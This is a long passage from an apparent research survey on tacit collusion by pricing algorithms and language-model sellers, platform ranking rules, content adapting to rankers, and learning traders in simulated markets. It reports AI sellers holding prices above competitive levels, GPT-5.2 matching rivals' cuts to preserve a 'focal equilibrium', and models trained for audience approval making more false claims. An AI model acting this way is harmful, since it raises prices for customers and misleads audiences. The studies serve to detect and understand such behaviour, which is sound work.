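*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studies sellers that have the same goal and information but run on different models. Lee used a cheap model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All four ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in each session, and Lee ran 20 sessions for each combination. The sellers' prompt was a shortened version of the first prompt in the GPT-4 experiment.

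The Nash price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. Extra profit, again on a scale from 0 (Nash) to 1 (monopoly), can be negative because prices far above the monopoly level also lose money.

| Sellers | Average price | Extra profit | Sessions that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
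| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Gemini raised prices mainly through its opening price. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell quickly over the first 30 rounds, and then both models almost stopped changing them, so a market that starts higher can stay higher. In four of the 20 sessions with only Gemini sellers, prices never came down from 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the Nash profit. The sellers nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

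The leader gained less than its followers. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. By charging six cents less, the DeepSeek sellers made an extra profit of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude when those two met, and Claude earned more than Gemini. All three did better than GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned a little more than DeepSeek.

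GPT sellers prevented most markets from settling, and only 11 of the 100 sessions with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The GPT sellers' notes contained a rule to stay near rivals' prices but no profit calculations, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. These results are weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general, because the sellers ran on GPT-5 nano, a very small model, with minimal reasoning. Keppo and colleagues confirmed their main findings with GPT-5 mini.

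Lee found no general effect of mixing models. Extra profit averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increases in markets with Gemini are also uncertain, because none remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven combinations tested. The strongest evidence of lower prices comes from the market with one of each model, where customers were nearly as well off as under competition.

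This result is compatible with the finding that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, because the two studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues weakened collusion by giving sellers unequal patience or data, which changes what a seller stands to gain or what it can detect. When they changed only the size of the model, prices stayed high and the larger model led, much as Gemini did. Both studies therefore suggest that a mixture of models does not, by itself, reliably protect customers.

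The choice of model can also explain why four sellers kept prices high in one study but not in the other. Four DeepSeek-R1 sellers raised prices 11% above the competitive level. Lee's four DeepSeek Flash sellers charged 13% more than the Nash price, but four Claude sellers charged over 40% more. A rule of thumb about how many sellers make a market competitive that holds for one model may therefore not apply to another.

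### A forced price cut in a copied market

High prices do not show whether sellers would punish a rival for undercutting them. In Lee's markets after round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. These responses are hard to interpret because other things may have changed in the same round.

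Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, isolate the rival's response to a price cut with a paired version of the deviation test. They copy a running market, including both sellers' histories and notes, force one seller in the copy to charge 10% less for one round, and then let both markets continue. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the same round of the original, it has matched the whole cut, which is a response of 1.

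Language models choose partly at random, so two copies of a market could diverge even without a price cut. Tran and Yu therefore use the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, in both markets. When they ran the test without a price cut, answers in the two markets were identical in 94–98% of calls to models on their own servers, but in only 23–45% of calls to models through OpenAI's service, where the same seed does not always produce the same answer. These mismatches add noise to the measurements but should not bias them.

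Even a rival that ignores the future would lower its price somewhat, because its most profitable price falls when the other seller's does. In this market, such a rival would typically match 29–44% of a cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable. To check that the test could detect punishment, they told two Qwen3-8B sellers to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one round at the Nash price. The response to a larger forced cut was 1.72 times the cut, and the seller that made the cut lost money.

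Like the test on Q-learners, this one forces only a single price cut, so it could miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cuts.

### High prices that come from fixed rules

A change of currency can reveal sellers that follow a simple rule instead of responding to the market. If every price, cost and product value in the demand formula is ten times as large, customers behave as before, and the Nash and monopoly prices also become ten times as large. Sellers that respond to demand should therefore keep the same price index, but the index will change for a seller that always adds 50 cents to its cost.

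| Pricing rule | Price at a cost of 1 | Price index | Price at a cost of 10 | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 1.47 | 0 | 14.73 | 0 |
| Cost plus 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 10.50 | −0.94 |
| Twice the cost | 2.00 | 1.17 | 20.00 | 1.17 |

Passing this check proves little, because a fixed rule can pass it too. Doubling the cost, the rule in the last row, gives the same index in both currencies.

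Tran and Yu applied the check to six open-weight models, testing one both with and without reasoning. The index changed in six of the seven cases. It fell from 0.96 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.75 to 0.09 for Mistral-7B and from 0.85 to −0.09 for Phi-4. With the original currency, an auditor looking only at prices would have found all three models pricing close to the level of a cartel.

Most of these sellers also charged high prices when the researchers told them that only the current round mattered. Qwen3-32B's index was 0.90 with that instruction and 0.96 without it, so the threat of future punishment cannot explain much of its high price. In the deviation test, Qwen3-32B was the only one of these models that responded to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price more than a short-sighted seller should, but it did so both with and without the instruction.

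Small models may copy numbers from the prompt. Without training, Qwen3-0.6B charged a median price of 8.60, far above the monopoly price of 1.93. When Tran and Yu added a line giving a "reference price" of 1.34, the model opened at exactly 1.34 in 51% of sessions. A company that shows its pricing agent a suggested retail price or last year's average could unintentionally shift prices in the same way.

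### Why two studies of GPT-5.2 disagree

Tran and Yu also repeated the GPT-4 experiment with newer models. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, stayed close to the Nash price and showed no sign of retaliating against price cuts. But GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort matched forced cuts in full, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a rival that only maximizes current profit.

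This was the only one of the nine models tested in pricing that punished a price cut without instructions to do so. In one session, both sellers charged about $1.81, and one seller wrote in its plan that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Many of the plans included a rule to match a rival's cuts. Like a shop's promise to match any lower price, this rule means that whoever cuts first gains customers for only one round.

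The researchers then rebuilt that session with the same prices and notes, but told the sellers that only the current round mattered. The response dropped to 0.40, about what a short-sighted rival would show. GPT-5.2 therefore followed its written rule only when future profits counted. This is good evidence that the matching served a long-term goal, though it comes from four forced price cuts in a single session.

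The evidence from profits is less clear. The forced price cuts lost about as much money against the short-sighted sellers as against those that matched in full, partly because the seller that made the cut also changed its later prices. The case that GPT-5.2 punished the cuts therefore depends on how strongly it responded.

Fish and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 reproduces their main results, but Tran and Yu found cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Prices were supracompetitive in all eight of Tran and Yu's sessions, averaging above the Nash price over the last 50 rounds. But one pair settled so far above the monopoly price that it earned only 61% of the Nash profit, and two pairs were still lowering their prices when the session ended. Average profit was 14% above the Nash level, a difference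 that could be due to chance with so few sessions.

Shorter sessions may account for some of the rest. Tran and Yu stopped after 100 rounds instead of 300, so sellers that started very high had less time to come down to a profitable price. They also used only the first of the two prompts.

The evidence that GPT-4 punished its rivals is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's from the round before. When the rival's price was 10 cents higher, the seller's next price was about 1 cent higher with the first prompt and 0.2 cents higher with the second. They considered this consistent with rewards and punishments. But Tran and Yu found a link twice as strong as the one with the first prompt among gpt-oss-20b sellers whose objective covered only the current round, which gave them no reason to punish. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 enforced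 its high prices, though it may have.

### What sellers learn from the rivals they train against

In all the experiments so far, the language models were not trained further. Tran and Yu also trained small models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. Their training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same situation and makes the more profitable choices more likely. They trained the model against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained seller with a copy of itself and applied the deviation test. The table shows the first training run against each kind of rival.

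| Rival in training | Price when paired with a copy | Profit compared with Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Cost plus 0.50 | 1.05 times | 0.00 | No |
| A seller that copies its last price | Twice the cost | 1.50 times | 0.00 | Yes |
| A seller that often undercuts it | Twice the cost | 1.49 times | 1.00 | No |

The last two pairs look the same to anyone who sees only their prices and profits. In the first, either seller could undercut the other and the other would not respond. The model had learned not to cut its price because its training rival always copied the cut. But that rival never cut its price first, so the model never had a chance to learn how to respond to a cut.

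The rival that undercut the model charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of the rounds. The model learned to copy these cuts, which was immediately profitable because the rival soon returned to its high price. When two copies of the trained model met, each copied the other's cuts, so undercutting was unprofitable. A company that trains its pricing software to cope with an aggressive competitor could therefore end up with software that keeps prices high when a competitor uses it too.

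This happened in four of nine training runs, and two of those four passed the test only narrowly. The results are statistically consistent with a true share anywhere from 14% to 79%. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. Among larger Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B, three of nine pairs enforced high prices.

Copying a rival's price is also a weak deterrent. In the first run, a 10% cut earned the seller an extra 0.395 of a round's Nash profit. If each seller then copies the other's previous price, they take turns charging the lower price, and the one that cut first loses 0.434 in the next round, gains 0.395 in the one after, and so on. The cut loses money overall only if the seller values each round at more than 91% of the one before. Cuts of up to 5% are profitable even when the rival copies them, partly because both sellers were charging more than the monopoly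 price.

In training, the model would have earned about 5% more by answering the rival's price cuts with a price war than by copying them. When the model set a price well below both the Nash price and the rival's own price, the rival stopped undercutting for ten rounds. The model did not learn to do this in any run. It tried a price war only 5 to 23 times per run, in about 40,000 answers to a cut, so the training method had very little to reinforce. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, learned to use the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience.

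Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a price war and trained the model as though it had chosen the price war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to use price wars, doing so in 30–58% of its own responses. In three of the runs, copies of the model started a price war only in situations like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. At the higher price where the copies normally settled, they only matched a 10% cut, so undercutting was still profitable.

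In the remaining run, the copies answered price cuts of every size with a price war, and every cut lost money. But in one of the 40 sessions, their prices drifted apart in the first few rounds and set off a price war that ended with both sellers charging only what the product cost to make.

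## Experiments with ranking and recommendation systems

In the pricing experiments so far, customers could compare every seller's product. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (Xu, Lee and Tan, 2023) simulates a marketplace with three Q-learning sellers and a recommender that chooses which products each shopper sees.

Each of three sellers offers one hotel and picks one of ten prices between $50 and $259. The platform shows each shopper two of the hotels. Shoppers can see prices in the list, but finding out how well a hotel suits them takes effort. Xu and colleagues estimated shoppers' tastes and search costs from 1,067 Expedia searches in which the site had listed hotels in random order, so its usual ranking could not distort the estimates.

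In every round, the recommender scores each possible list at the current prices and shows the best one. One version maximizes sellers' revenue, which suits a platform that takes a commission. Another maximizes shoppers' utility, the value of what they buy minus the price and the effort of searching. Only the sellers learn, because the recommender already has the demand model and just re-optimizes each round.

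The table gives averages over 50 runs, at the end of 3 million rounds.

| Recommender | Price | Sellers' revenue (random order = 100) | Shoppers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes revenue | $238 | 119 | 0.37 |
| Shows hotels at random | $166 | 100 | 0.48 |
| Maximizes utility | $91 | 54 | 0.65 |

A small example shows how the recommender changes what a seller learns. Suppose all three hotels charge $200, and each gets 10 bookings from every 100 shoppers who see it. Of 300 shoppers, 200 see each hotel, so each hotel earns $4,000. One hotel then cuts its price to $150. It now gets 14 bookings from every 100 shoppers who see it, and the hotel listed beside it gets 7.

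| Recommender | Shoppers who see the cheaper hotel | Its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Shows hotels at random | 200 | $4,200 |
| Maximizes revenue | 0 | $0 |
| Maximizes utility | 300 | $6,300 |

The revenue-maximizing recommender drops the cheaper hotel because a list brings in $4,000 per 100 shoppers without it and $3,500 with it. The seller learns that the price cut was a mistake. Under the utility-maximizing recommender, the same cut increases the seller's revenue by more than half.

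### Is this collusion?

The sellers did not need to punish one another to keep prices high, although Xu and colleagues describe those prices as collusive. When the researchers replaced the Q-learners with simpler algorithms that track only the average revenue from each price, the results barely changed, at $234, $166 and $99. These sellers cannot remember a rival's price, so they cannot retaliate against a cut. The recommender had already made undercutting unprofitable in the round when it happened.

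The evidence is even clearer for sellers that tried to maximize bookings instead of revenue. They charged about $51, close to the minimum, under the random and utility-maximizing recommenders, but $181 under the revenue-maximizing one, because it would have stopped showing a cheap hotel.

The high price may be the Nash equilibrium price for a market with that recommender. Xu and colleagues do not rule this out, because they compare prices with those under random display. Either way, shoppers pay more, and changing the sellers' software might not help them much.

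A platform can give shoppers' interests considerable weight and still raise prices. With equal weights on revenue and shoppers' utility, the average price was $215. It fell below the random-display price only when the weight on revenue was somewhere between a quarter and a half.

Showing more hotels did not always help shoppers. Under the utility-maximizing recommender, the price rose from $69 with one hotel on the list to $91 with two and $131 with all three, because a recommender that shows every hotel cannot leave out an expensive one. Utility was highest with two hotels. Shoppers did best with all three when the hotels differed only in price, but when tastes mattered more, adding the third hotel doubled the price from $88 to $176 and left shoppers worse off.

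These simulated shoppers can buy only what the platform shows them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would weaken if many shoppers already knew the products. The simulated shoppers never leave for another site, but the Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire* quotes Xu as saying that platforms sometimes consider shoppers' welfare to keep them from leaving. A commercial recommender would also have to estimate demand from data that its own lists had shaped.

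### Rules that reward price cuts

A marketplace can also lower prices with much less information about shoppers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies fixed rules that give extra exposure to sellers that cut their prices. In its theoretical analysis, these rules can greatly help shoppers even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

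In simulations with learning sellers, Johnson and colleagues found that the gains may require a rule that considers past behavior and treats sellers unequally. One reason is that sellers can take turns being the cheaper one. If a platform shows only the cheaper of two sellers, one can charge $9.90 and the other $10, and they can swap prices every round. Both then earn good profits, and shoppers never see a low price.

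A ranking rule that takes past rounds into account can disrupt this. For example, the seller that won the last round might keep its place unless its rival is at least $1 cheaper. The rival then has to charge $8.90 to get its turn, and the first seller has to charge $7.90 to win the place back. But two sellers with the same price may then get very different exposure, which a marketplace might find hard to justify to them.

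The utility-maximizing recommender in the hotel market also rewards price cuts, but it requires a detailed model of what shoppers want. A price-based rule is easier to run but may hide a product that some shoppers would pay more for.

*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for a rule that chooses which sellers to display. The goal is to maximize consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), the learned rule sets a price ceiling for each pair of posted prices and displays every seller at or below it. If the sellers charge 1.60 and 1.80 and the ceiling is 1.70, shoppers see only the seller charging 1.60.

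The platform learns in these two studies, but not at the same time as the sellers. It commits to a rule, lets Q-learning sellers adapt to it from scratch, and uses the outcome to improve the rule. The platform is therefore like the optimizer that commits to a strategy and lets a learner respond. A real marketplace cannot make its sellers relearn from scratch for every rule it tries, so it would need a good simulation of how they learn.

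Coordination between sellers can benefit shoppers when sellers also bid for advertising positions. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), learning algorithms choose both a price and an ad bid. When searching takes shoppers a lot of effort, the algorithms can coordinate on low bids, which reduces the sellers' costs and leads to lower prices. Giving sellers more information about the bids made collusion only slightly stronger, whereas extra information made bidding more competitive in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated auctions.

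### When the platform and sellers both learn

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) is one of the few studies in which the platform and the sellers learn at the same time. Six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. They learn how aggressively to optimize their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. The platform learns how much its ranking should depend on bids rather than quality, which products to badge, and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better by comparison.

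The AI shopping agent that makes the purchases is a fixed formula, not a language model. It gives extra weight to products that appear near the top, carry a badge or have a persuasive description. Affonso based these biases on published tests of language models, including one in which shopping agents chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
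| Nobody, with products ranked by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers and platform | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Joint learning reduces consumer surplus by more than twice the 17.4% expected from adding the separate effects. When the platform ranks by quality, the best products hold the top positions, where persuasive descriptions work best, so the sellers' tactics mostly push the agent towards good products. When the platform ranks by bids, the seller of a poor product can buy the top position and use the same tactics there. The worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

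Affonso also fixed the platform's ranking and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' tactics helped shoppers when bids made up at most two thirds of the ranking, but reduced consumer surplus by 69% when the ranking ignored quality. The tests do not show where between those two points the effect reverses.

Affonso calls the joint behavior "vertical tacit collusion". Shoppers lose because they get worse products, not because prices rise, and the collusion involves no enforcement. The platform and the sellers do not communicate, and each only has to notice what earns more, without knowing that the agent is biased.

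The size of the effect depends heavily on how poorly the simulated agent judges products. Being listed first adds 1.30 to a product's score, while quality and price together separate the best product from the worst by only about 0.05. With the same weights and no biases, the agent would choose almost at random, and consumer surplus would be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 shoppers get when everybody exploits the biased agent. In the fair market, the bias is useful because the platform puts the best product first. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra loss from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6.

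The simulated platform also earns money only from bids and loses nothing when shoppers get a bad deal. Real shoppers might stop using the agent or the site, and the agent's developer might fix its biases. But some human involvement would not remove the problem. Even when people overrode half of the agent's choices, consumer surplus was 15.1% lower than in the fair market.

### Content written for a fixed ranker

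Publishers can adapt to a ranking by changing their text. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of this adaptation in six domains, with 20 search queries per domain and 5 to 10 documents per query. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the documents and stayed fixed throughout.

After each ranking, a statistical model identified the five features that best distinguished the top 10% of documents from the rest. It chose from 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations. A second language model then rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to bring those features closer to the top 10%'s average, with instructions to preserve the facts. A third model scored each document's quality from 1 to 5.

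The table shows the correlation between a document's quality and its similarity to the winning documents. A correlation of 1 would mean the documents most like the winners were always the best, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
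| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation was weak at the start and fell in every domain, though not steadily. For news, it was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, then dropped to 0.060 by round 20. Quality improved in retail, fell most in books, and changed little elsewhere. So the documents did not generally get worse, but looking like a winner became a poorer sign of quality.

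Rewriting alone does not seem to explain this. When Gao and colleagues gave the rewriter random targets, the correlation was almost unchanged in retail, rose slightly in debate and fell by 0.036 in news, compared with a fall of 0.104 in the main experiment. The debate comparison is weak because the correlation in the random-target runs started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall.

This simulation has no readers. The operators of a real search engine might notice that people quickly leave pages that look good but contain little information, and retrain the ranker. The simulated publishers also get unusually clear information about what the ranker rewards. Real publishers see only some of the results, often late, and may take much longer than 20 rounds to adapt as much.

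### Models trained to please an audience

The rewriter in CHASE followed instructions and did not learn. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead trained the models that wrote the text. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 different people, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The audience model stayed fixed, and no platform ranked the texts.

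A language model wrote two texts about each product, candidate or news story, and a simulated audience voted between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning text. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false claims and other problems.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model's texts no better than the original model's.

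| Task and problem | Qwen's win rate | Texts with the problem, before and after | Llama's win rate | Texts with the problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The best-known figure from this work, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, refers to Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell in the same task, although its posts also became more popular. In the sales task, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more votes. Training for approval therefore often increased false claims, but false claims and approval did not always rise together. The models made these claims even though they were prompted to be truthful.

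Human participants shared the simulated audience's taste to some extent. El and Zou showed them pairs of product descriptions, and they preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But neither the participants nor the simulated audience bought the products. Customers can return a product that does not match its description, leave a bad review or stop trusting the seller. A platform that learned from those reactions might penalize false claims that a single vote rewards.

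### Recommenders whose users are agents

The audience can also consist of real agents. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a forum site where AI agents post and vote while humans can only watch. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested recommendation methods on ten weeks of Moltbook records, covering 175,021 agents and about 2.4 million posts. Li, Han and Zhang trained the methods on the first nine weeks and measured how well each predicted which new forums an agent would use in the tenth.

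Recommending the most popular forums worked about as well as any other method tested. On average, a list of the ten most popular contained 2.3% of the new forums an agent went on to use. The best method, which recommends forums that share many users with those the agent already visits, scored 2.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A standard method that learns a profile of each user's tastes scored only 1.5%. It did even worse for the most active agents, so a shortage of data about each agent doesn't fully explain the low score.

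The descriptions that owners write for their agents were almost useless for recommending forums. An agent with a profile about cryptocurrency, for example, did not reliably join cryptocurrency forums. Recommendations did not get worse when the gap between training and testing grew from one week to four, whereas human tastes usually drift enough to make older data less useful.

Li and colleagues suggest that many agents have no lasting preferences, because they share the same underlying models and remember little between sessions. If so, agents on a site for humans could weaken the patterns its recommender relies on, and the site might have to identify the agents and exclude their activity from its training data. But the test excluded every forum an agent had already used, so it could not detect an agent that kept returning to a favorite forum.

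The recommenders in this study ran only on past records, so they never influenced what the agents saw. Moltbook's own pages did influence what agents saw, but the records do not include what those pages displayed. Popular forums may therefore have attracted agents because the site made them easy to find, and the agents' activity would then have made those forums look even more popular.

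## Simulated financial markets with learning traders

A large order to buy a company's shares suggests that the buyer knows something good about the company, so the dealer, or market maker, raises the price. How far to raise it depends on the behavior of informed traders, which the market maker has to learn. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which traders use Q-learning to learn which orders to place, while the market maker revises its pricing rule as orders come in.

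### The Kyle market

The simulation builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, informed traders know what an asset will be worth when the round ends. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The market maker sees only the total order flow, *y*, which is all the buying minus all the selling, and cannot tell who placed which order. It sets the price

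*p* = *m* + *λy*

where *m* is the asset's average value and *λ* is the price impact, the amount by which one more share in the order flow raises the price. If the asset turns out to be worth *v*, a trader who bought *x* shares makes a profit of

(*v* − *p*)*x*

Suppose the average value is $100, the price impact is 1 cent, and two informed traders know that the asset is worth $112. The table leaves out noise traders.

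| Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit per trader | Price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (Nash) | $108 | $1,600 | $4 |
| 350 | $107 | $1,750 | $5 |
| 300 (cartel) | $106 | $1,800 | $6 |

Traders can collude by buying less, much as sellers can collude by charging more. The traders are just as tempted to deviate, because one who orders 450 shares while the other stays at 300 earns $2,025 and leaves the other with $1,350.

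The market maker estimates how much an order reveals about the asset's value by fitting a straight line to the order flows and subsequent values from the last 10,000 rounds. Suppose the value is always $12 above or below average, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 400 shares. If the informed traders order 800 shares in total, the line has a slope of 1.2 cents per share. If they cut back to 600, each share becomes a stronger sign of the asset's value, and the slope rises to about 1.4 cents. A market maker that priced on this information alone would make their later trades more expensive. The traders see only values and prices, so they cannot tell a change in the pricing rule from a change in other people's orders.

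In the main experiment, this part of the market maker's learning has almost no effect. The market also contains investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below average and selling when it is above. When there are many of these investors, the market maker can pass nearly every order on to them, so it sets prices more to manage its own inventory than to match the asset's value. With the paper's settings, its estimate of that value gets a weight of less than one millionth in the price. The pricing rule is therefore almost fixed, and the traders are mainly learning about each other. Dou and colleagues report that their results also hold when the market maker uses Q-learning.

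### Restraint that depends on the last price

With little noise and many investors who ignore news, two Q-learning traders ended up with profits about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, as in the middle row of the table. These profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

Each trader remembered the last price and the last value. If the price had moved far towards the value, somebody must have ordered a lot. The traders learned to order little after a moderate price move and a lot after a large one, which economists call a price-trigger strategy.

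The two traders reached it in stages. While both were still choosing at random, large orders earned the most, so both settled on them. Competition then reduced the profits from large orders and lowered their stored values. Occasional experiments showed that small orders did better after a moderate price move. When both traders ordered little, the next price move was also moderate, so the situation repeated. After a strong move, large orders were still the best choice, which worked as a punishment although neither algorithm had any concept of punishment.

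Dou and colleagues tested how the traders responded to an unexpected noise order that pushed the price against them. An order equal to 0.25% of a typical trade had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similarly aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker response in the one after. When the researchers forced one trader to order more, it gained for one round, and then both traded aggressively and lost money. Without the last price in their memory, the traders made no excess profit.

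This last result is good evidence that the excess profit depends on reacting to prices. The evidence for a trigger is weaker. The traders' tables round prices to 31 levels, and the smallest shock was probably about a tenth of the distance between two levels, so it would often have left the rounded price unchanged. All the shocks also moved the price against the traders. In the pricing simulations, sellers responded with the same price war whether a rival raised or cut its price, so it would be useful to test shocks in the traders' favor here too. A loss after one forced trade also does not rule out a profitable longer plan.

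### Restraint that comes from bad luck

When noise is heavy, or few investors ignore news, a trader can infer little from the last price about what the other trader did. Under these conditions, when one trader was forced to increase its order, the other did not react. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because of a bias in how the algorithms learn.

Suppose one trader orders 300 shares and the other is choosing between 300 and 450, while noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 500.

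| Order | Profit if noise traders buy | Profit if they sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $300 | $3,300 | $1,800 |
| 450 | −$225 | $4,275 | $2,025 |

The larger order is better on average, but a run of bad luck can push the trader's estimate of its value below that of the smaller one. The trader then stops placing the larger order, so the low estimate is never corrected. A run of good luck has no such lasting effect, because the trader keeps placing the order and the estimate comes back down. Noise affects larger orders more, so the trader abandons them more often than it should.

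Extensive practice does not remove this bias. Each new result moves a stored value 1% of the way toward that result, so the last 300 tries carry about 95% of the weight, however many came before. A smaller step would average out more of the luck but would also slow learning.

The two kinds of restraint respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
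| Where it appears | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | Heavy noise, or few such investors |
| More noise | Lower excess profit | Higher excess profit |
| More patient traders | Higher excess profit | Little effect |
| More traders | Lower excess profit, from four traders up | Lower excess profit |

Excess profit is therefore highest when noise is very low or very high. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the outcome as collusive at both extremes but not in the middle, although the original paper reports some excess profit at all noise levels.

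In both cases, prices become less accurate and the market becomes less liquid. In the earlier example, when each trader trades 350 shares instead of 400, the traders' profits rise by 9% but the price error rises by 25%. The investors who ignore news bear most of the losses, and the market maker roughly breaks even. A regulator that limited the algorithms' memory might prevent price triggers but, according to Dou and colleagues, could make the learning bias worse.

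Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, since Dou and colleagues rule out agreement, communication and intent. Their definition requires only excess profits and a chance to gain in the short run at the others' expense. If collusion requires enforcement, the learning bias does not qualify, as they acknowledge, but it makes prices less accurate whatever it is called.

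The traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which at one round per second would take from about eight months to nearly 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets first. As with the pricing algorithms, though, what they learn there may not carry over to trading against rivals trained separately.

### Traders that plan ahead

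The Q-learning traders described so far learned only which order to place in each situation. The group's newer research is about traders that anticipate how today's orders will change tomorrow's market. Knowledge at Wharton presented this research in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes how these traders can exploit investors who buy because a price has risen.

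Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The informed traders buy together and keep buying after the price reaches $110. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $116. The informed traders then sell to them as the price falls back to $110. The informed traders profit from the bubble as well as the news, and the trend followers have paid more for the asset than it is worth.

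This is harder to coordinate than trading less. Once a large bubble has formed, each informed trader wants to sell before the others do. If no bubble forms, the others have little left to take away from a trader that stopped cooperating. When trend following was strong, simulated traders with a planning module still learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating. They used a more complicated price trigger. Bubbles can also form downwards, when traders push the price too low before buying back.

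Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, because awareness of being in a laboratory cannot affect an algorithm's behavior. But a simulation is still informative only if its market resembles the real one, since the group's results show that the same algorithm learns different behavior when the noise changes. Real trend followers might also give up after losing money several times, and arbitrageurs with enough capital could bet against the bubble.

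### Bubbles among language models

Language models can produce price bubbles without any training in the market. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in an experiment that economists have long used with human participants. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies of each of two models. The auction rules were fixed, and the models could adapt only through the market record and their own notes.

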